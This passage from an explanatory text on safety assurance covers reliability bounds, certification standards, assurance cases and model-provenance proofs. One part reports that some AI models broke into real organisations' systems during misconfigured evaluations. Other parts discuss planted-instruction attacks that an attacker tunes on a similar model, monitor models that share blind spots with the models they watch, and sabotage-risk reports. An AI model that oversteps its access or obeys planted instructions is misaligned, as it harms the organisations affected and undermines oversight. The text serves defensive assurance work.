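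Littlewood and Rushby describe a rule that avoids this problem by multiplying the two bounds and adding the doubts about them. If someone is 95 percent confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90 percent confident that p_B is too, their doubts of 5 and 10 percent add up to 15 percent, so they can be 85 percent confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million.

The formula also covers only failures to act. A monitor can act when it shouldn't, and the reliability of the other channel doesn't protect against that. On an American Airlines flight in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data and reset part of the electronics. The readings were correct because the aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast, and the pilots' displays went blank as they tried to recover. The monitor did what its designers had specified, so proving that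 it met its specification would not have helped.

### Common-cause failure

The two channels in the car do share something if both get the distance from the same camera. Suppose the assumption that this distance is accurate is false on one demand in 10,000, and that the car then always crashes. The bound becomes

1/10,000 + 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1.1/10,000.

The assumption accounts for ten elevenths of the total. If engineers spend a year on the monitor and reduce its chance of imperfection to 1 in 1,000, the total falls only to 1.01 in 10,000. If they instead add a radar that is wrong on only one in ten of the demands on which the camera is wrong, and have the car brake when either sensor reports a short gap, the total falls to 2 in 100,000.

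A *common-cause failure* is a failure of several parts for the same reason. Littlewood and Rushby account for it by adding a term C, the probability that a shared fault defeats both channels, so their full bound is C + p_A × p_B. They suggest a cautious value of 1 in 100,000 for C, which is the limit British nuclear regulation recommends for such claims. With the values of p_A and p_B above, the total is 2 in 100,000. Making both channels ten or a hundred times better would at most halve this total, because C would stay the same.

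The shared fault may be a mistaken assumption rather than a device. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on the way from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in control issued correct commands but could not transmit them. A separate device measured the fuel level, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, and it classed this one as working. The designers' flawed test of whether a computer was working had disabled both the pumping and the alarm.

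Tests rarely reveal such links in time. Butler and Finelli consider program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, a system that takes a vote among three of them would fail about 3 times in 10 billion hours. If joint failures actually happened once in 10 million hours, the failure rate would be several hundred times that estimate, yet the versions could run together for a century without a joint failure.

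Identical copies are another common cause of failure because they share the same software faults. *GURU* cites such faults as the dominant common-cause concern in digital control of nuclear plants. Identical copies also change what the car's 1 in 100,000 means for a fleet. The monitor has a 99 percent chance of being perfect and a 1 percent chance of having a flaw, which every car would share. If the fleet meets a million demands a day, the bound allows an average of ten collisions a day. That average combines a 99 percent chance of none with a 1 percent chance of up to a thousand a day until someone finds the flaw. A regulator may reasonably object to the second possibility more than the average suggests.

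Pairing learned components works poorly for the same reason. *GURU* points out that a language model reviewing another model's actions often shares that model's training lineage and blind spots, so text that misleads one may well mislead the other.

### When an attacker chooses the demands

Both the test rule and the two-channel formula assume that demands arrive at random, but an attacker chooses them. Suppose the language model in the office agent obeys one planted instruction in 1,000 (p_A), and the mail monitor has a 1 in 100 chance of containing an exploitable bug (p_B). The formula then bounds the chance that a planted instruction succeeds at 1 in 100,000. But the attacker can try thousands of texts on a similar model and send only the one that works, so p_A is close to 1 for the messages the attacker sends. The bound for those messages is therefore about p_B, or 1 in 100.

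That figure is the chance that the bug exists, not the failure rate per email, so the designer should rely only on the monitor against an attacker.

Frequencies of natural faults also no longer apply under attack. A camera may misjudge the distance on one demand in 10,000 because of dirt and glare, but a person who points a laser at it can make it fail every time. An assumption holds under attack only if the attacker cannot make it false, so for each assumption the designer has to ask who could do so and what resources they would need.

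### Adding up the contracts

The channels above back each other up. The components in a chain of contracts do not, because the car is safe only if all of them keep their contracts. If a proof shows that the car can't hit the one ahead while every contract holds, then a collision requires at least one violation. The probability of this is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

P(E₁ or E₂ or … or E_k) ≤ P(E₁) + P(E₂) + … + P(E_k).

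This is the *union bound*. Suppose the car has five components, with these chances of a violation in an hour of driving:

| Component | Violation of its contract | Chance per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility sensor | It does not report fog | 10 in a million |
| Perception | An estimate is more than 1 m off | 50 in a million |
| Planner | It orders braking too late | 1 in a million |
| Computer and wiring | An order does not arrive in time | 4 in a million |
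| Brakes | They deliver less than 4 m/s² | 10 in a million |
| Any of the five | | At most 75 in a million |

The bound holds whether or not the components fail independently, so fog that affects both the visibility sensor and the camera doesn't invalidate it. But the bound can overstate the risk. If the other violations happened only in hours when perception also failed, the true figure would be 50 in a million. When no component guarantees an assumption, such as that nobody cuts in, the sum also needs to include the chance that the assumption fails, unless the final claim excludes those cases.

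Each entry has to cover the whole hour, not a single image. At 20 images a second, a one-in-a-million chance of a violation per image brings the union bound for the hour to 7.2 percent.

The uncertainties in the individual figures also add up. If each of the five figures comes from tests with 95 percent confidence, the designer can be only 75 percent confident that all five are right. To be 95 percent confident in the total, the designer needs 99 percent confidence in each figure, which raises the test rule from 3/n to about 4.6/n and so requires about 50 percent more trials.

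### How much to trust the learned part

Tests support only modest claims about a complex component, so a designer can try to improve the component or arrange the system so that a modest claim is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for the second approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They believe that confidence in a critical component requires an almost complete understanding of its behaviour, which is infeasible for learned components. Adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a network give a wrong answer, show how far anyone is from such an understanding. Developers also cannot validate the claim that two learned components fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore trust the learned component as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems.

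Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish systems whose guards engineers can assure by conventional means from systems whose guards they can't. The office agent can belong to the first group, because its monitor needs only addresses and labels, which conventional software can handle. The car mostly belongs to the second. Its monitor can calculate braking perfectly, but it needs to know where the other cars are, and that information usually comes from a learned perception system. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that nobody can assure the accuracy of such a system's picture of the world. In the calculation for the car, the perception system is the shared camera, whose 1 in 10,000 figure dominated the result. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest reducing the trust that perception needs, for example with diverse sensors and very narrow operational domains.

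Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, complain that attention is shifting from the safe use of AI to "safe AI", which they consider backwards. The formula supports their view when a strong guard is available, because p_A then needs to be only moderately small. When the guard itself depends on perception, the system also needs better learned components, so the two approaches have to be combined.

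### Where the probabilities come from

A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still object to its inputs. There is only one monitor, which either has a flaw or doesn't, so nobody can estimate the probability of a flaw by building a hundred monitors and counting the flawed ones. Nor can anyone run trials to estimate how likely it is that the specification says what we meant. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from how developers built the software, because the available methods did not inspire confidence. Littlewood and Rushby admit that there is no experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection, and call their figure of 1 in 100 deliberately conservative.

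Leaving out such judgements doesn't help, since a clean record proves little by itself. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain, n hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another n. (If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, the chance of surviving t more hours is n/(n + t).)

*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks the assessor for a single judgement, that the system is free of faults with probability at least θ. It makes no further assumption about how often a faulty system would fail, and calculates with the worst case. A system that fails with probability q on each demand will pass n tests and then fail on the next demand with probability q(1 − q)ⁿ. This is small if q is large, because the tests would have exposed the fault, and also if q is small, because failures are then rare. It never exceeds 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. After n clean demands, the probability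 of failure on the next one is therefore at most

(1 − θ)/(θen).

If we start out 90% confident that a system has no faults (θ = 0.9) and it then handles 1,000 demands without failing, the chance that it fails on the next demand is at most about 1 in 24,000, whatever its unknown failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby report that, by this reasoning, n failure-free hours can support confidence in about 10n more.

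They combine this with *bootstrapping*, in which a company tests the car for 1,000 hours and then lets a few cars drive another 10,000. If nothing goes wrong, the 11,000 hours support 110,000 more, and so on. Six such rounds take the total beyond a billion hours. People on the road bear the risk in every round, and a single failure refutes the claim that the car is free of faults.

The guarantee also depends on the system staying the same. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the company behind a language model may update it without the system owner's control, so the assessed configuration may no longer exist. A proof about the monitor still holds after such an update, but the monitor's test record remains useful only if the new model doesn't produce kinds of requests the monitor has never handled.

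The Bayesian reply reduces the guesswork to one number, θ. With θ = 0.9, the chance of surviving 10n more hours is at least 92 percent, but 90 of those percentage points were assumed before the first test. They have to be justified by the proof, the review of the specification, and the record of similar software. For an assumption like "we have thought of every hazard", there may be no such record, in which case any figure is an opinion. The calculation is still useful, because a designer who is unsure whether the camera's figure is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 3,000 can conclude in either case that more work on the monitor would be wasted.

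The following table gives, for each mechanism, the assumption that most needs a number and the way it usually fails.

| Mechanism | What it guarantees | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests without a failure | A failure probability below 3/n, with 95% confidence | The trials resemble real use, and the system doesn't change | An attacker finds a case that nobody tried |
| Neural network verifier | Outputs within bounds for every input in a stated set | The set contains the inputs that occur in use | A new image lies outside every verified set |
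| Randomized smoothing | The same answer after any small change to the input, with high probability | Real disturbances are that small | The original answer was wrong |
| Output limits and grammars | Every output has a permitted value or form | Permitted outputs are safe | The network reports 65 m for a car 40 m ahead |
| Contracts | The system has a property if every component keeps its contract | Something guarantees each component's assumptions | Fog makes an assumption false, and no component is at fault |
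| Verified kernel | Programs affect each other's data only through permitted channels | The hardware and the configuration are correct | An engineer grants one permission too many |
| Monitor with a verified fallback | The system stays where the fallback can still prevent an accident | Measurements and braking power are as stated | The monitor relies on the same wrong distance as the network |
| Control barrier function | Corrected commands keep the system in the safe set | The equations of motion are accurate, and a permitted command always exists | Two conditions leave no permitted command |
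| Shield | The learner takes no action after which a violation could become unavoidable | The simplified model includes everything the surroundings can do | Something happens that the model left out |
| Removal of tools | The agent can't carry out an action | No other tool has the same effect | Data leaves in the terms of a web search |
| Plan fixed in advance | Planted text can't add a step | The contents of the planned steps are harmless | Planted text changes what an email contains |
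| Information-flow labels | Confidential data reaches only permitted recipients | Labels are correct, and all data passes the monitor | A file has the wrong label, or a user approves every request |
| Policy engine | Every call it checks obeys the written rules | The rules express what the company meant | A rule misstates the policy |
| Proof against a world model | The probability of harm is below a limit in the model | The model allows for what really happens | An action has an effect that nobody modelled |

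## Obtaining certification and keeping it valid

An aircraft needs the approval of an authority that did not build it, even if the designer is satisfied with the proofs and calculations. By issuing a certificate, the authority attests that the applicant followed an agreed process and that reviewers examined the evidence for a stated use. This is usually weaker assurance than a proof, because reviewers can only sample the evidence and judge whether it is good enough. But reviewers also consider questions that a proof leaves out, such as whether the requirements make sense and how mechanics will maintain the equipment.

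The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Within about two years, two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Both times, false readings from a single sensor led a control program to push the nose down repeatedly. The program worked as specified, but Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it.

### Aircraft

The main standard for aircraft software is still DO-178C, from 2011. Europe uses an equivalent, ED-12C, published by EUROCAE, which also runs a course on it called *ED-12C Aviation Software Standards*. The standard sorts software into five levels by the worst effect of a failure, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, and level D software 26.

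Many of the objectives concern traceability and tests. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For "brake if the gap is short and the car is moving", this takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. Engineers also examine how the software responds to equipment failures and invalid inputs, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

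DO-333, the formal-methods supplement published with DO-178C, lets proofs replace some reviews and tests. The method of proof must be sound, and the applicant must justify every assumption. The verified core of a monitor could therefore earn certification credit under existing rules. Some tests on the actual computer remain necessary, because a proof about the program doesn't cover the hardware.

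A neural network fits these rules badly. Processing a single image executes almost every statement in the network's code, so one test gives nearly full coverage without showing whether the network will handle the next image correctly. Traceability fails too, because nobody can identify the weights that implement a requirement such as "the estimate is within a metre".

SAE International, a US engineering association, and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to the joint committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and the European working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting documents to follow in June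 2027.

The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled data and stop learning before they go into service. It will also go no higher than level C, where a failure reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's work but should not cause a crash. It could still be useful for more critical functions, because ARP4754, the standard for whole aircraft systems, lets a designer divide a function between two independent parts, one at level A and one at level C, if both would have to fail to cause a catastrophe. A learned controller at level C could then work alongside a conventional monitor at level A, such as one that follows the ASTM F3269 practice for runtime assurance.

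The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wants evidence that an AI system works safely within its declared operational domain, and a plan for detecting problems after deployment. Its first proposed rules on AI, published in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act, apply to systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period ended in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to respond to the comments in September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on systems that work with little or no human intervention.

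Under one of EASA's principles, a tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need approval if people rely on its output without such a check. By this principle, a language model could write proofs without needing approval, but the program that checks them would need it.

Individual products can be certified before the general rules are in place. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA was working on several AI certification projects, and that its AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, thought a system for detecting other air traffic might be certified early in 2026.

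*GURU* states that official guidance for nuclear power, aviation and national security now requires independent checks on learned components, but much of the guidance it lists only recommends such checks or may still change. This is because the list includes a gap assessment, a proposed rule, concept papers and the unfinished joint standard.

### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electronics malfunction. The second edition, from 2018, is in force, and a third is in preparation. Engineers assign each hazard a level from A to D, according to how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver could prevent the accident. Private companies, not governments, assess the product and the development process and issue certificates, and carmakers usually ask their suppliers for the result.

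A network that misses a grey car in fog has not malfunctioned in this sense, because it computes exactly what its training produced. A second standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers such hazards. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the learned component, show that their data suit the operational domain, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. It does not specify how many errors are acceptable. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary document that ISO must turn into a full standard or withdraw within six years.

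### Components certified on assumed conditions

Suppose a supplier wants to sell the same braking monitor to several carmakers before it knows which cars will use it. Under ISO 26262, such a product is a *safety element out of context*. The supplier develops the monitor for assumed requirements and conditions, which it lists in a safety manual. An assessor then certifies the monitor on these assumptions, and each carmaker has to confirm that they are true of its own car.

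| Supplier's assumption | What the carmaker finds | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking gives at least 4 m/s² | 4.6 m/s² with a full load, but 3.5 with a trailer | Only without a trailer |
| The measured distance is at most 1 m off | True in all tests in daylight | Only in daylight |
| A new measurement arrives at least every 0.05 s | One arrives every 0.04 s | Yes |
| The motor stops driving the wheels when the monitor brakes | The motor's software has no such function | No |

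At 25 m/s, the monitor calculates a safe distance of 61.6 m, but with a trailer the car brakes at only 3.5 m/s² and needs about 74 m. In the worst case covered by the formula, it would hit the car ahead at about 34 km/h. The carmaker can switch the system off when a trailer is attached, or ask the supplier for a version that calculates with 3.5 m/s². It also has to get the missing function added to the motor's software. The monitor's certificate is genuine, but it doesn't apply to this car until both problems are fixed.

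The best-known failure of this kind destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried a navigation unit that had worked well on Ariane 4. According to the inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the unit's software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The programmers had left this conversion unprotected because the number could not get that large on Ariane 4, but horizontal speed built up about five times as fast on Ariane 5's flight path.

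About 37 seconds after ignition, the number exceeded the limit and the unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swivelled the nozzles so far that the rocket broke up. The failed calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it kept running because Ariane 4 had needed it for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

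The unit's requirements did not include Ariane 5's flight path, and nobody tested the unit against that path. If the supplier's documents had listed "this number stays below 32,768" as an assumption to confirm, a simulation of the new flight path would have shown it was false.

### Assurance cases

An *assurance case*, which many engineers call a safety case, is a structured argument that the evidence as a whole shows a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO 26262 requires one, while DO-178C leaves the connection between its objectives and safety largely implicit. Lee and colleagues describe the common division of an assurance case into claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

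The main claim for the office agent might be that it does not send confidential data outside the company. The argument is that data can leave only through the mail gateway, that the gateway blocks everything labelled "confidential", and that confidential files have this label. Each step needs its own support.

| Supporting claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The gateway never sends labelled data to an outside address | A proof about version 3.2 of the gateway, checked by a small program |
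| Confidential files carry the label | A test in which auditors read 3,000 randomly chosen confidential files and found the label on all of them |
| Data can leave only through the gateway | An assumption about the network's configuration, which a program checks every hour |

The proof covers every possible message, but the test shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that fewer than one confidential file in 1,000 lacks the label. If the company has 200,000 confidential files, up to 200 may be unprotected. The main claim is therefore too strong, and the designer has to weaken it or find a better way to label files. Writing out the case exposes this problem, which would be easy to miss if the proof and the audit were in separate reports.

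The assumption about the configuration needs as much attention. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations. A misconfigured boundary can fail even if every program that enforces it is correct.

An assurance case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) concluded that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. Reviewers can counter this by looking for reasons why each claim might be false and recording how the designer answered them.

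### Safety cases for frontier models

Lee and colleagues explain why traditional safety cases fit general-purpose AI poorly. An aircraft's designers decide what it will do and then check that it does so, whereas the developers of a large model discover many of its abilities only after training. They also often lack a reliable standard of correct behaviour, so they argue that the model is no worse than whatever people used before. This argument is reassuring only to the extent that the older system was safe.

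Several proposed cases for such models are based on the claim that the model cannot do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack, with tests that the model fails as evidence. This argument gets weaker as models improve, and a developer whose model passes the tests needs a different argument, for example that a monitor would stop an attack.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. For models that could speed up AI research, it also provides for a review before large-scale use inside the company. In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. The report put the risk of a resulting catastrophe at "very low, but not completely negligible".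 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and broadly agreed.

OpenAI's September 2026 statement applies safety cases earlier, to training. This makes sense for agents, because an agent that learns by using real tools can do damage before anyone decides whether to release it, and a safety case that covers only the finished product would come too late to prevent that damage.

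These steps are voluntary, and the developer decides whether its own argument is good enough. In aviation, an outside authority makes that decision and can ground the aircraft.

### What a change invalidates

A certificate applies to a particular version of a system, but developers update AI systems often. After a change, they have to work out which evidence still applies.

| Change | Evidence that survives | Evidence to redo |
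|---|---|---|
| New weights | Proofs about monitors, kernels and policies that assume nothing about the model | All tests of the model and all proofs about its network |
| A new tool | Proofs about the existing tools, if the new one can't change what they rely on | The label rule for the new tool, and the analysis of what it makes possible together with the others |
| A new policy | The proof that the engine enforces whatever rules it has | Checks that the rules say what the company means, and tests of how many tasks the agent can still complete |
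| Drift out of the operational domain | Every proof, as an "if-then" statement | The evidence that the "if" part is still true |

If the evidence consists mainly of tests, new weights require more recertification work than any other change. If a fleet of cars has driven a million hours without a collision and then gets a new perception network, that record is evidence about the old network. Keeping the weight changes small doesn't help much, because nobody can show that the network's behaviour will change only slightly on every image. Proofs about small networks are easier to redo because a verifier can be rerun automatically, though it may find a counterexample this time.

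With contracts, replacing a network requires fresh evidence only for the new network's own contract, but the car's overall test record still starts again from zero.

A solver like the one in OpenShell's prover can show that a new policy allows nothing the old one refused. The new policy may still stop the agent from doing its work or from sending a warning that someone needs.

Drift is easy to overlook because it happens without anyone changing the system. For example, worn brakes may no longer achieve a deceleration of 4 m/s², or the company may start storing confidential data in a kind of file that its labelling program can't read.

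Some regulators approve certain changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of a medical device that uses AI submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the intended changes, how the company will test each one, and the results it must achieve. If a later update stays within the plan, the company doesn't need a new approval. This suits a network that its developer retrains every few months on similar data, but not a language model that gains abilities nobody predicted or that an outside supplier replaces without notice.

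### Monitoring assumptions in service

Keeping an assurance case up to date is mostly manual work. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found this work expensive and error-prone, and found that engineers tend to overestimate how much a change affects. The paper proposes connecting the case to the running system.

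The assurance case is a diagram in which each claim has machine-readable notes. A note can name the monitor that checks an assumption or estimate the work needed to regenerate the evidence. If the monitor detects a violation, the software marks the claim as "reopened" and attaches the monitor's log. A second kind of monitor keeps a confidence score for a claim and reopens the claim if the score falls below a threshold such as 0.95.

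After an update or a persistent alarm, the software follows the links between claims and evidence and marks each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. Engineers then decide whether each invalid or uncertain claim needs a new proof, a simulation or a manual review, starting with the most critical or the easiest to restore. The software can repeat simple checks by itself.

In the car, one claim would be that the brakes can slow it by at least 4 m/s². Each time the car brakes fully on a level road, a monitor can check the measured deceleration against that minimum. If the measurement is 3.6 m/s², the braking claim must be reopened, along with any claim about safe following distance that relies on it.

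Reopening a claim in a document doesn't make the car any safer, so the designer also has to decide in advance what the car does while the claim is open, such as keeping a following distance long enough for braking at 3.5 m/s² or driving to a garage at low speed. The monitor may detect the problem too late, because drivers rarely brake fully and the first measurement may come in an emergency. It can check only assumptions that somebody wrote down and that a sensor can measure.

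Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only part of this. Their example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear storage site, slows down above one radiation level and stops for retrieval above a higher one. They verified models of the robot with two tools and wrote software that updates the assurance case automatically when one tool's specifications or results change. Engineers must link the other tool's results by hand. They have designed, but not built, the in-service monitoring and the sorting of claims after an update.

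### Checking which model answered

A company that uses a language model over the internet may not notice when the provider replaces the model, because the replies can look as competent as before.

FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, addresses this problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes how the prototype produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a 6.5 MB file that binds the provider to one set of weights. It can then attach to each reply a proof that anyone with the commitment can check. An outside evaluator could test the model with a given commitment, and the company could name that commitment in its assurance case.

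The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and is enough for roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on a processor with 24 threads.

Most of the computation goes into producing the proofs. Compared with running the same model normally, the overhead was about 72 times per graphics processor, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Hardly any company would accept this for every reply, but spot checks could be practical. If the provider has to answer before it learns which replies it must prove, proving one in 100 adds about 72 percent to the total computation. A provider that secretly used another model for one reply in ten would then have a 95 percent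 chance of being caught within about 3,000 replies.

The trusted base is fairly small, since a correct checker should not accept a false claim even from a faulty or dishonest prover. The developers proved in Lean that the protocol has this property, and they supply a slow checker written in Lean and a faster one in C++. The two checkers agreed on every test proof. But the developers don't guarantee that their paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

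A valid proof establishes only that the approved model wrote the reply. The reply may still be wrong, or the model may have been following a planted instruction. The proof also doesn't cover the tools, policy or configuration around the model, so the company has to check those separately.
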